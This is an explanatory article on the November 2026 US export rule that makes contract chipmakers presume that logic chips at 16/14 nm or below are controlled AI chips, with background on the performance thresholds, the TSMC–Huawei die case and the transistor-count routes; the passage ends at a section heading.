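# The November 2026 US export rule on chips made at 16 nm, 14 nm and below: what it requires of contract chipmakers

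## How can a US rule decide whose chips a Taiwanese factory makes?

On 19 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) into force. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once while the agency is still taking comments. One part of it leaves contract chipmakers with fewer ways to show that a chip they make for a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip. By the next day TSMC of Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker, had ordered a halt to affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US export licence, according to two people familiar with the matter, cited in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026).

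TSMC is a Taiwanese company that makes most of its chips in Taiwan, and the customers whose orders it stopped are Chinese. The equipment and software in the factory connect such an order to the United States. Factories use that equipment to make nearly every kind of chip, so BIS has to pick out the few it wants to control, partly by their computing power and partly by where they are going and who owns the companies involved.

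### Designers, foundries and packaging companies

Most companies that sell advanced processors do not manufacture them. Chip designers such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD produce a design file for the circuit and pay a foundry, such as TSMC or the contract business of South Korea's Samsung, to make it. The foundry builds the circuits onto a silicon wafer through many rounds of photolithography (printing a pattern with light), etching and deposition. A packaging company then cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, mounts them on a base with electrical connections, and tests the finished product.

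US regulations call the designer an "IC designer" (IC stands for integrated circuit), the foundry a "front-end fabricator", and the packaging company an "OSAT" (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the last two terms in its January 2025 foundry rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which the November 2026 rule amends. TSMC, Samsung and Intel are foundries that also package chips, and all three are on BIS's list of approved packaging companies.

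This division of labour makes export control harder because the designer and the foundry know different things about the chip. The designer knows how fast it is, while the foundry knows which process it used and how big the die is but may well not know the speed. BIS conceded in the January 2025 rule that a contract can forbid a foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A foundry that ships bare dies to another company's packaging plant may also never learn what they end up inside. It would therefore have trouble noticing if a customer lied about a chip's performance. BIS responded by making foundries presume that certain chips are controlled AI chips until somebody trustworthy shows otherwise.

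The chips in question are logic chips, which process data rather than store it. BIS identifies them by their production process, or "node", which is named for a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). That length once matched a real dimension of the transistor, but it now mainly identifies a generation of the technology. Smaller numbers mean later generations, with more transistors per square millimetre and usually lower power use for the same work. Foundries choose their own labels, so TSMC's 16 nm and Samsung's 14 nm are the same generation, and BIS writes "16/14 nanometer node" to cover both. At most foundries, this was also the first generation with "non-planar" transistors, in which the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin instead of lying flat.

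Most leading AI chips are made at 7 nm or smaller, according to The Straits Times. The 16/14 nm threshold is therefore some way behind the leading edge, and the restrictions cover many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging also matter, particularly for AI chips. A processor that multiplies very quickly is not much use if it spends its time waiting for data. HBM reduces the wait by stacking memory dies and placing them right beside the processor, with a very wide, very short connection between the stack and the processor. Advanced packaging makes that connection. It can also join several processor dies so closely that they work as one large chip.

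That last use explains why BIS regulates packaging companies. BIS described a scheme in which a customer orders a die just small enough not to arouse the foundry's suspicion, then hires a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds the limits.

BIS also controls HBM separately, under a rule it added in December 2024. The rule covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre of package area, when it is going to China or another country under a US arms embargo. Once HBM is in the same package as a logic chip, and the package's main function is processing, only the limits for processors apply.

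### How American law applies to a factory in Taiwan

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover three kinds of movement. An export is a shipment out of the United States. BIS has long counted software offered for download abroad as well as physical goods, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer changes an item's user or use within a single foreign country, so a delivery from a Taiwanese factory to a customer in Taiwan can require a US licence.

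All of this applies only to items that are "subject to the EAR". Goods leaving a warehouse in California obviously are. A chip that has never been near the United States becomes subject to the EAR through the foreign direct product rule, which has two branches:

- The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software.
- The item comes out of a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is itself the direct product of such technology or software.

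The branch about plants is usually the one that matters for a foundry. If an essential machine on the production line, such as an etching tool, is the product of controlled American technology, then every wafer that goes through the machine is a product of that machine. The chips on the wafer meet this branch of the rule even if the foundry bought the machine outright ten years ago and no American has touched it since. BIS holds that production of advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. This is hard to dispute for TSMC and Samsung, which both rely on equipment from American makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

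American tools alone are not enough, because each of the several foreign direct product rules also sets conditions about the goods, the destination or the customer. The rule for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, covers only chips that meet the performance thresholds in the US control list, and related products. A phone processor made on the same machines would normally fall outside it.

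BIS used to limit this rule by destination as well. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that the November 2026 rule keeps the scope worldwide. A sufficiently powerful chip made with American tools is therefore subject to US law wherever it is going. Whether it also needs a licence still depends on the destination.

Another version of the rule depends on the customer. In October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to its Entity List, a register of foreign parties subject to special licence requirements. Their entries are marked "footnote 4". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that a foundry making chips for these companies needs a BIS licence before it can send the chips to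 them or to anybody acting for them. This applies however powerful the chip is. The method only works for companies that BIS has already identified and named.

BIS has no police in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company obeys its rules mostly for commercial reasons. In the November 2026 rule, BIS lists measures it may take where countries tolerate evasion, including Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for the foreign companies involved. A foundry that could no longer buy American machines, spare parts or software would probably not stay competitive for long. TSMC said publicly that it would comply with the new rule.

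### Which chips count: entry 3A090.a

The US control list gives every controlled product a code. Advanced computing chips have the code 3A090, and paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful of them. BIS gave the entry its present structure in a rule of October 2023. The 2022 limits had been too easy to design around, and BIS had found that some chips outside them were nearly as good for training AI models as the chips inside.

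The entry depends on two quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much computing the chip can do, and performance density measures how tightly that computing is packed:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

$$\text{performance density} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{\text{applicable die area (mm}^2)}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate is the step D = A × B + C, and running a neural network consists mostly of repeating it. The factor of 2 reflects how data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the "TOPS" or "TFLOPS" figure the manufacturer advertises.

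Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so a raw count would make the same chip look more powerful when it uses them. Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this out. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to a TPP of 4,800.

A few conventions keep manufacturers from understating a chip's TPP. The speed used is the theoretical maximum, even if the chip rarely reaches it in use. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the one with the highest TPP counts. If it contains several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

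A chip meets the limits of 3A090.a if it has either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.

These figures are from the entry as reprinted in BIS's February 2025 correction to the foundry rule. Morrison Foerster does not mention any change to them among the effects of the November 2026 rule.

Nvidia's H200 makes a good worked example, because BIS itself uses it as a yardstick: in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a rule of January 2026, BIS moved applications to send the H200 and comparable chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Nvidia's data sheet gives the H200 a speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the hardware skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only the speed without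 the shortcut, which is half as much, or 1,979 trillion. Then

$$\text{TPP} = 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832.$$

With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. The processor die has an area of 814 square millimetres. The HBM stacks beside it do not count towards the area because they are memory, not logic. Dividing the TPP of 15,832 by 814 gives a performance density of about 19.4. The H200's TPP and performance density are each more than three times the respective thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92, so its classification is clear.

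The density test is there for smaller chips and makes no difference to one like that. If 4,800 were the only limit, a designer could split one large processor into several small ones, each below the limit, and leave the buyer to reconnect them. A hypothetical data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,000 has a density of about 6.7 on a die of 300 square millimetres, which makes it a 3A090.a chip. If the same computing power is spread over 400 square millimetres, the density falls to 5 and the chip moves to the neighbouring entry 3A090.b, where a licence exception (a standing permission for shipments that meet set conditions) is available for data-centre chips.

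The less efficient chip gets gentler treatment, but a buyer needs more silicon to get a given amount of computing from it, and that silicon is harder to fit into one package. A designer can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors, because only logic dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area.

### The exclusion for chips that are not for data centres

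On performance alone, some chips for games consoles or cars would count as restricted AI chips. Note 2 to the entry excludes many of them. A chip is not covered by either 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters".

The invented chip has a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres, which meets the limits of 3A090.a. The entry does not cover the chip at all if its designer developed it for cars and sells it only for cars, but it does if the designer advertises the same silicon for servers.

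A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under 3A090.a whatever its purpose, including gaming. Under the February 2025 text, however, the maker of such a gaming chip could still qualify for licence exceptions not available for 3A090.a data-centre chips.

This is a reasonable enough way to spare consumer goods, but it is almost impossible for a foundry to check. An engineer can measure a die's area but cannot tell from the die how the customer intends to use it or will market it next year. If performance were the foundry's only concern, a customer with a chip below 4,800 could still get it released by promising that it was for cars.

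Under the presumption that BIS created in January 2025, a foundry or packaging company that wants to ship a logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below must assume that it is a 3A090.a chip and that it is designed or marketed for data centres. The second assumption stops the company from easily using Note 2 to avoid the control.

### Where the chip is going, and who owns the customer

BIS sorts foreign countries into lettered groups. Group D is for countries of concern, and the number after the colon shows the reason. D:1 is for national security, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for a US arms embargo. A country can be in several of these groups at once, and China is in all three. Russia, Iran and North Korea are also in D:5, while D:4 includes some countries on good terms with Washington, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Hong Kong counts as part of China for export-control purposes.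 Macau is not in D:5, which is why the chip rules repeatedly use the phrase "Macau or a destination specified in Country Group D:5".

The list of destinations for which exporters need a licence has grown and shrunk. The first controls, in October 2022, targeted China. In October 2023 BIS extended them to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 because chips were at risk of reaching China through third countries. It left out countries that also belong to certain groups of US partners. In January 2025 BIS issued a worldwide licence requirement as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced.

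The November 2026 rule formally rescinds that scheme and goes back to D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if BIS receives the required reports.

The headquarters test applies a control according to where a company, or the ultimate parent at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters. If licences depended only on a list of destination countries, a company in Shenzhen could avoid them by ordering chips through a subsidiary in Japan, a close US partner where the chips can be sent without a licence. Under the headquarters test, a 3A090.a chip for that subsidiary needs a licence even if the chip never enters China.

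The test has also affected an application's chances of approval. Under the October 2023 policy, BIS would presume denial for goods going to Macau, a D:5 country, or a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in either. It would presume approval for other buyers in the remaining licence destinations.

The test works on a subsidiary whose parent is publicly recorded, but it is much less effective against a front company whose papers conceal the real owner. In January 2025, BIS reported "persistent efforts" by Chinese and other entities to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

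When Nvidia sells a finished processor, the obvious company to check is the buyer. A foundry's customer, however, is normally the chip's designer, and the finished chips may go to a packaging plant in one country and a warehouse in another before anyone uses them. The part of the November 2026 rule that concerns foundries is therefore based on the designer. According to Morrison Foerster, which ways of overcoming the presumption remain open depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

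## Why do US rules draw a line at 16 nm and 14 nm?

The limits in 3A090.a are based on computing power, not node, but the presumption starts at 16/14 nm. BIS took that line from an earlier rule with a different purpose. In October 2022, it needed to identify which factories inside China were advanced enough to cut off from American equipment, and it chose the generation at which most foundries changed the shape of the transistor.

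### From flat transistors to fins

A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a channel in the silicon, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns the current on or off. In a planar transistor, the gate sits on top of a flat channel and controls it only from above. This works well when the channel is long, but when it is very short, current leaks through the silicon underneath, where the gate can't stop it, even when the transistor is switched off. TSMC's *Transistor Structure* describes this weak control over short channels as a fundamental limit on shrinking planar transistors.

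The industry reached the limit of planar transistors just after 28 nm. The next planar node, 20 nm, fitted in 30 to 50% more transistors, according to New Electronics' *What makes FinFETs so compelling*, but they leaked current badly and performance improved far less than at the previous step. Foundries also had to print some layers in two passes. Many customers saw little reason to leave 28 nm.

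The FinFET (fin field-effect transistor) solves the problem by standing the channel on edge, so that the gate can wrap around three sides of it. This also gives the current more surface to flow along. TechInsights' *FinFET Transistors* gives the effective width of the channel as

$$\text{effective width} = 2 \times \text{fin height} + \text{fin width}.$$

A fin 40 nm high and 8 nm wide (round numbers, for illustration) has an effective width of 88 nm. TSMC's first FinFET process placed its fins 48 nm apart, so each 48 nm strip of silicon would carry current as if it were nearly twice as wide. A designer can use the extra current to switch faster, or lower the supply voltage and keep the same speed. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of power because the energy of each switch rises with the square of the voltage.

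Intel was the first to switch from planar transistors to FinFETs, at 22 nm, and the other foundries followed at 16/14 nm. TSMC put FinFETs into production in 2014. Semiconductor Digest's *TSMC's Integrated 16nm FinFET Technology Platform* reports that TSMC's 16 nm process ran 35% faster or used 55% less power than its 28 nm planar process, and had twice the transistor density.

Finished chips show a similar gain. Density depends on the design as well as the process, so it is best to compare chips of the same kind. These are four large data-centre processors from Nvidia:

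| Chip | Process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Millions of transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 | 28 nm, planar | 8.0 | 601 | 13 |
| P100 | 16 nm, FinFET | 15.3 | 610 | 25 |
| A100 | 7 nm, FinFET | 54.2 | 826 | 66 |
| H100 | 5 nm class, FinFET | 80 | 814 | 98 |

The M40 and P100 figures come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia Pascal P100 architecture deep dive*. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) gives 10,175 square nanometres per transistor for a current GPU, which matches the H100's density.

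Transistor density nearly doubled between 28 and 16 nm, then almost quadrupled between 16 nm and the H100, with no further change in the basic type of transistor. Foundries learned to make that type at 16/14 nm, and TSMC refined it down to 5 nm. This is a good reason to care about 16/14 nm if the concern is what a factory might do next, even though chips at that level are not dense by today's standards.

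### October 2022: sorting Chinese factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted supplies to any chip factory in China that made at least one of the following:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors, or at a node of 16/14 nm or less
- DRAM, the usual working memory of computers, at 18 nm half-pitch (half the spacing of the repeated lines on the chip) or less
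- NAND flash, the memory used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

BIS said it was concerned about chips with small dimensions because they run faster, store more and compute more efficiently, all of which helps with weapons design and other military work.

The first item joins its two conditions with "or", so a Chinese factory making FinFETs at 22 nm, as Intel once did, would fall under the rule because of its transistors alone. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) combined the two conditions, referring to non-planar chips "of 16nm or 14nm, or below". It also said that "non-planar" includes gate-all-around transistors, the successors to FinFETs, in which the gate surrounds the channel.

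Once a factory crossed the line, a supplier needed a licence for anything subject to the EAR that it knew would be used to develop or make chips there. BIS would presume denial, but would decide case by case if the factory's owner had its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries. Americans also needed a licence to ship, help ship or service foreign goods for the factory, even if those goods were not subject to the EAR. A supplier of chipmaking equipment or materials could also need a licence if it did not know what a Chinese factory made.

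The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents US chip companies, responded sharply to this last point. It wrote that most sellers of ordinary commercial items "have no way of knowing" whether the items will end up in a covered factory, since there may be several layers of buyers in between, and it asked BIS to publish a list of the factories. BIS had estimated that the factory restrictions would produce about 25 extra licence applications a year, while the association counted the products affected by the whole rule in the tens of millions. A company may have to investigate thousands of sales to find the one that needs an application, and the association objected mostly to that work.

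### October 2023 and December 2024: measuring chips, warning foundries, naming factories

In October 2023 BIS also began using the distinction between planar and non-planar transistors in its new performance density test. Only the area of dies with non-planar transistors counts in the test's denominator, but having such transistors does not by itself make a chip controlled.

The same package of rules extended the factory restrictions from China and Macau to the other countries under a US arms embargo, and dealt with foundries directly for the first time. BIS added five "red flags", circumstances that should make a company suspect that an export is going to a forbidden user or use. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe new warning signs and checks meant to help foundries recognise restricted designs from countries of concern. A red flag obliges a company to examine an order more closely, but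 whether the order is allowed still depends on what the chip can do.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight more red flags, wider controls on foreign-made chipmaking equipment, and a new definition of advanced DRAM, besides the control on HBM. The new definition uses the area of a memory cell and the amount of data stored per square millimetre instead of the half-pitch. For memory, BIS thus replaced a node-like number with quantities an engineer can measure, but it kept 16/14 nm for logic. On the same day, BIS added more companies to the Entity List, partly because suppliers had asked it to identify the factories. This partly met the association's request, though BIS told exporters to keep checking companies it had not named.

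Under these rules, an advanced chip's node alone did not stop a Chinese designer from ordering it abroad. A 16 nm or 5 nm chip made in Taiwan needed a licence if its performance met the limits in 3A090, if it was going into a supercomputer in China, or if a company under special Entity List restrictions was involved. BIS had placed 28 Chinese organisations under the "footnote 4" version of those restrictions in October 2022, including the processor designers Phytium and Hygon. Any other Chinese company could have TSMC make a phone processor on a process for which a factory in Shanghai could not buy American tools. The January 2025 rule brought together the node limits on what Chinese factories could buy and the performance limits on what Chinese designers could have made abroad.

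### The argument over node and performance

The best argument for a node threshold is that the foundry runs the process, so it knows which node it is using. A customer could easily lie to the foundry about a chip's speed or purpose, but could not pass off a 7 nm chip as a 28 nm one.

A node's name alone would be a weak basis for a rule. The fins in TSMC's "16 nm" process are 48 nm apart, and one company's 10 nm process can be closer to another company's 14 nm process than to that company's 10 nm process. The rule's term "non-planar" solves much of this problem because it describes the transistor's shape. A 16 nm process renamed "22 nm" would still produce fins, which are visible under an electron microscope when the chip is cut open.

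The association's complaint that suppliers cannot tell what a factory makes is therefore much weaker when the factory itself does the checking. Its other objection applies much better in that case. It warned that many of the chips covered by the 2022 rule were already in tens of millions of consumer products, or soon would be. It asked whether the thresholds would ever move, and pointed out that the US government had lifted export controls on consumer encryption and satellite-navigation software once they were in wide use.

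The association was especially concerned about the performance limits, which it expected laptops, phones and cars to reach in time. Any fixed threshold has this problem, but it is worse for the node threshold, because ordinary products had passed 16 nm years before BIS wrote the rule. BIS may not regard this as a defect. The association quoted Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, who said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

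Nvidia's P100 shows how much a line at 16 nm takes in. PC Gamer gives its peak speed as 21 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

$$\text{TPP} = 21 \times 16 = 336.$$

The P100 was Nvidia's flagship data-centre chip on the 16 nm process, and it reaches 7% of the 4,800 limit. Its performance density is about 0.55, while the H200's is 19.4, or 35 times as high. Transistor density rose only about fourfold between the two chips. Most of the remaining improvement comes from design, above all from circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, which the P100 lacks. Nvidia said that many design changes, as well as the 16 nm process, helped reduce the P100's own power consumption.

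If design matters this much, then the node is a poor guide to performance. It also follows that an old node could produce a better AI chip than the P100. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tries to work out how much better. It starts by asking how much a chip gains from a newer node alone, and splits the work of running a neural network into three parts: work limited by memory bandwidth, by raw computing power, and by delays such as waiting for a single piece of data. If these take up shares $r_{bw}$, $r_c$ and $r_l$ of the running time, and the new node speeds them up by factors $s_{bw}$, $s_c$ and $s_l$, then

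$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{r_{bw}}{s_{bw}} + \dfrac{r_c}{s_c} + \dfrac{r_l}{s_l}}.$$

Going from 12 nm, an improved version of the 16 nm generation, to 3 nm makes computing about 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each can run a little over twice as fast. Memory does not get faster, because a 12 nm chip can use the same HBM. For a language model, the article puts computing at 64% of the time and delays at 10%, which leaves 26% for memory. The job as a whole therefore runs only 2.9 times as fast. Even if everything except memory took no time, the gain could not exceed 1/0.26, or about 3.8.

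Good design can close a gap of that size. The article models a specialised 12 nm chip, Galileo, and finds that it can outperform Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100 on AI work. Galileo is a simulation, though, and its advantage comes from being more specialised than the Nvidia chips. A competitor using the same ideas at 5 nm would be ahead by up to 2.6 times, on the article's figures, and would need less than half the power for the same circuits. The result also depends on fast memory, which BIS controls separately.

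This evidence counts against using the node to measure how powerful a chip is, but it also counts against moving the line down to 7 nm, where most leading AI chips begin. A determined designer might build a useful AI chip at 12 nm, and a foundry that checked only its newest processes would miss it. Keeping the line at 16/14 nm covers such a chip but also catches a great many phone, car and network chips, so a workable rule needs a way to exempt them.

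## How did the January 2025 rule make foundries check their customers' chips?

In autumn 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's best AI processors, and found a TSMC die inside. Huawei is on the Entity List, so TSMC would have needed a US licence to make chips for it. TSMC had apparently made the die for a different customer. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered chips from TSMC that matched that die, and that TSMC then stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo said at the time that it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

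The estimated quantities are far too large to be a few stray sample orders. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the matching design over a few years. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in* gives a somewhat lower figure, enough 7 nm-class silicon for around a million Huawei processors with two dies each, or about two million dies.

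In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain chips at 7 nm or below for AI accelerators and graphics processors, Reuters reported. BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter without writing a regulation, but the letter binds only the company that receives it. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, as Verdict notes, and issued the foundry rule, which applied to the whole industry.

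### What happened to TSMC

In October 2024 TSMC said it was in contact with the Commerce Department and had no sign that it was under investigation, according to heise online. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC was under investigation and might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*, so a $1 billion fine would imply at least $500 million in unauthorised sales.

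Export-control fines of $1 billion or more are rare. For comparison, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (Reuters, in Claims Journal, 2025) cites the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 after shipping more than $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. In February 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, then the nominee to oversee US export controls, told senators that reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei were "a huge concern".

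The department usually starts such a case by sending the company a proposed charging letter, which lists the dates and values of the violations and calculates a fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. The department had taken no official action against TSMC by April 2025, and it does not seem to have penalized the company since. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay just over $252 million for sending chipmaking equipment to the Chinese foundry SMIC. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) ranks this as the second-highest penalty in BIS history, after Seagate's. By that ranking, TSMC had not been fined more than Applied Materials by then, and no later TSMC settlement was known by early December 2026.

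### The trouble with the earlier red flags

Red Flag 19, which BIS had added in October 2023, covered this kind of order. It required a foundry to be suspicious of any product with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. If the foundry could not resolve its doubts, it had to ask BIS for an opinion or a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also meet the limits in 3A090. The red flag gave foundries no guidance on those chips. It also worked poorly for bare dies, because the foundry may never see the HBM that is later placed beside them.

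BIS wrote that the risk of a designer misdescribing its chip "is not hypothetical". Companies had also been asking for clearer instructions on how to check that a chip was below the limits, and BIS presented the new rule partly as a response to them. It relied on facts that manufacturers can establish themselves: the node, and the number of transistors in the finished product, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

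### The presumption

The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. It covers what BIS calls "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits", which are logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors at any node. BIS takes its definition of "16/14 nm" from a 2016 industry roadmap.

A foundry or packaging company that can't overcome the presumption for such a chip must follow every requirement that applies to 3A090.a data-centre chips. A customer's assurance can overcome the presumption only through one of the routes in the rule.

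Nobody else has to make this presumption, so a distributor who later resells the same chip can classify it by its actual performance. The presumption also doesn't cover items under the control list's entries for computers, so BIS expected it to matter mainly when a foundry ships chips to a designer or a packaging company.

In its February 2025 correction, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that unless the presumption was overcome, a chip needed a licence to go anywhere in the world, even from Taiwan to Japan. Other 3A090.a chips, such as a finished processor that Nvidia sells to a customer, still needed licences only for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear from then on which parts of that rule were still valid.

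Nvidia's big processors are 3A090.a chips, so no attestation can take them out of that entry. TSMC could supply them under a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which allows companies to move such chips for development, production or storage, as long as the recipient is a private company with no location, headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS had created the exception two days before the foundry rule, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025). The foundry rule narrowed the exception so that it covered 3A090.a chips only if their designer was "approved" or "authorised", statuses that also matter for the presumption.

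### Three routes around the presumption

A foundry or packaging company needed only one of these:

| Route | Who attests | To what | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer route | An approved or authorised chip designer | TPP and performance density are outside the limits of 3A090.a | None on who packages the chip |
| Foundry route | The foundry | The finished package is below the transistor limit | The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries |
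| Packager route | An approved packaging company | The finished package is below the transistor limit | That company packages the chip |

Only the designer route deals directly with performance. A data sheet is enough if it shows that the chip is outside 3A090.a, regardless of how many transistors the chip has. This helps designers of large processors that use their transistors for work other than matrix multiplication. BIS is in effect trusting the designer to know its own chip and describe it truthfully.

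The foundry and packager routes applied regardless of who designed the chip. A company in Shanghai could have a 7 nm chip made at TSMC without a licence under 3A090.a if TSMC or an approved packaging company finished the chip and confirmed that it had few enough transistors. The November 2026 rule closed both routes to designers in China and certain other countries.

Even so, the January 2025 rule would have made the Sophgo order much harder. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have used the designer route. To get its dies out of TSMC, it would have had to let TSMC or an approved company package them, and the packager would have known what else was in the package. These conditions prevent a customer from taking bare dies away and combining them with HBM elsewhere, which somebody trying to supply Huawei would want to do.

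### Counting transistors

The foundry and packager routes both use a figure that BIS calls the "aggregated approximated transistor count". For one die, the approximated count is

$$\text{transistor count} = \text{transistor density} \times \text{die area}.$$

The density is a property of the process. It is the number of transistors that can fit into a square millimetre at that node, and a particular design will usually have fewer. The aggregated count adds up the dies in the finished package:

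$$N = d_1A_1 + d_2A_2 + \dots + d_nA_n,$$

where $d$ is the density of the process behind each die and $A$ is the area of the die. Only logic dies at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, go into the sum, so HBM adds nothing to it.

To overcome the presumption, the total must be

- below 30 billion, whether or not the package contains HBM, or
- below 35 billion, if there is no HBM and the company completes the shipment in 2027, or
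- below 40 billion, if there is no HBM and the company completes the shipment in 2029 or later.

The rule has no separate figure for 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to last two years, but read literally, the rule drops the limit back to 30 billion for that year. The paragraph after the three routes contains a worse error. As worded, it makes foundries presume that a chip is controlled if the package has *fewer* than 30 billion transistors, the reverse of BIS's own explanation of the rule. BIS reprinted the whole entry in February 2025 to correct something else but fixed neither problem.

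As an example, take a 7 nm process with a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, which is about right for TSMC's. A die of 300 square millimetres has an approximated count of

$$300 \times 90 \text{ million} = 27 \text{ billion},$$

so a package with one such die passes. A package with two of them comes to 54 billion and fails. This is how BIS dealt with customers who order a modest die and have another company join several together.

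The estimate is often too high. For Nvidia's A100, which has an area of 826 square millimetres, the formula gives about 74 billion transistors, but the chip has 54.2 billion. BIS accepts overestimates because if the estimate is below the limit, the real number is too.

For borderline cases, BIS allows the foundry or packaging company to get a more exact number by counting the transistors in the chip's layout file with standard design software. If the 7 nm die has an area of 350 square millimetres, the formula gives 31.5 billion transistors, which is too many before 2027. But if the designer packed them no more tightly than Nvidia did in the A100, at 66 million per square millimetre, the count will be only about 23 billion and the chip will pass. If a contract forbids the foundry to analyse the design file, the customer may first have to agree to the count.

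A package with a single 16 nm die will stay under the limit of 30 billion transistors, with rare exceptions such as Cerebras's first processor, which took up most of a wafer. At a density of about 30 million transistors per square millimetre, a die would need an area of 1,000 square millimetres to reach the limit, and a standard lithography machine can't print more than about 858 square millimetres in one exposure. For an ordinary 16 nm car or network chip, the main constraint was who packaged it. A designer without approved or authorised status had to have the foundry itself or a company on BIS's list package its chip, even if the chip was far below the limits for AI.

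Newer nodes are a different matter. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, and Nvidia's figures make that look optimistic. The H200 uses the same processor die as the H100, with 80 billion transistors, and has a TPP of 15,832. If a designer shrank it in proportion to 29 billion transistors, counted from the layout file, the result would be

$$\text{TPP} = 15{,}832 \times \frac{29}{80} \approx 5{,}740.$$

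That is well over 4,800, the threshold at which a chip falls under 3A090.a whatever its purpose. The calculation is crude because some parts of a processor don't shrink along with the rest, but the margin leaves a fair amount of room for error.

A chip like this would still need a licence for China, because overcoming the presumption does not change the chip's actual performance. But the foundry would again be relying on its customer to disclose that performance. BIS described the routes as ways to "enhance the credibility" of what a customer says about a chip's performance. A low transistor count makes a customer's claim that its chip is not controlled more believable, but for a chip on a recent node it is far from proof.

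### Approved designers and packaging companies

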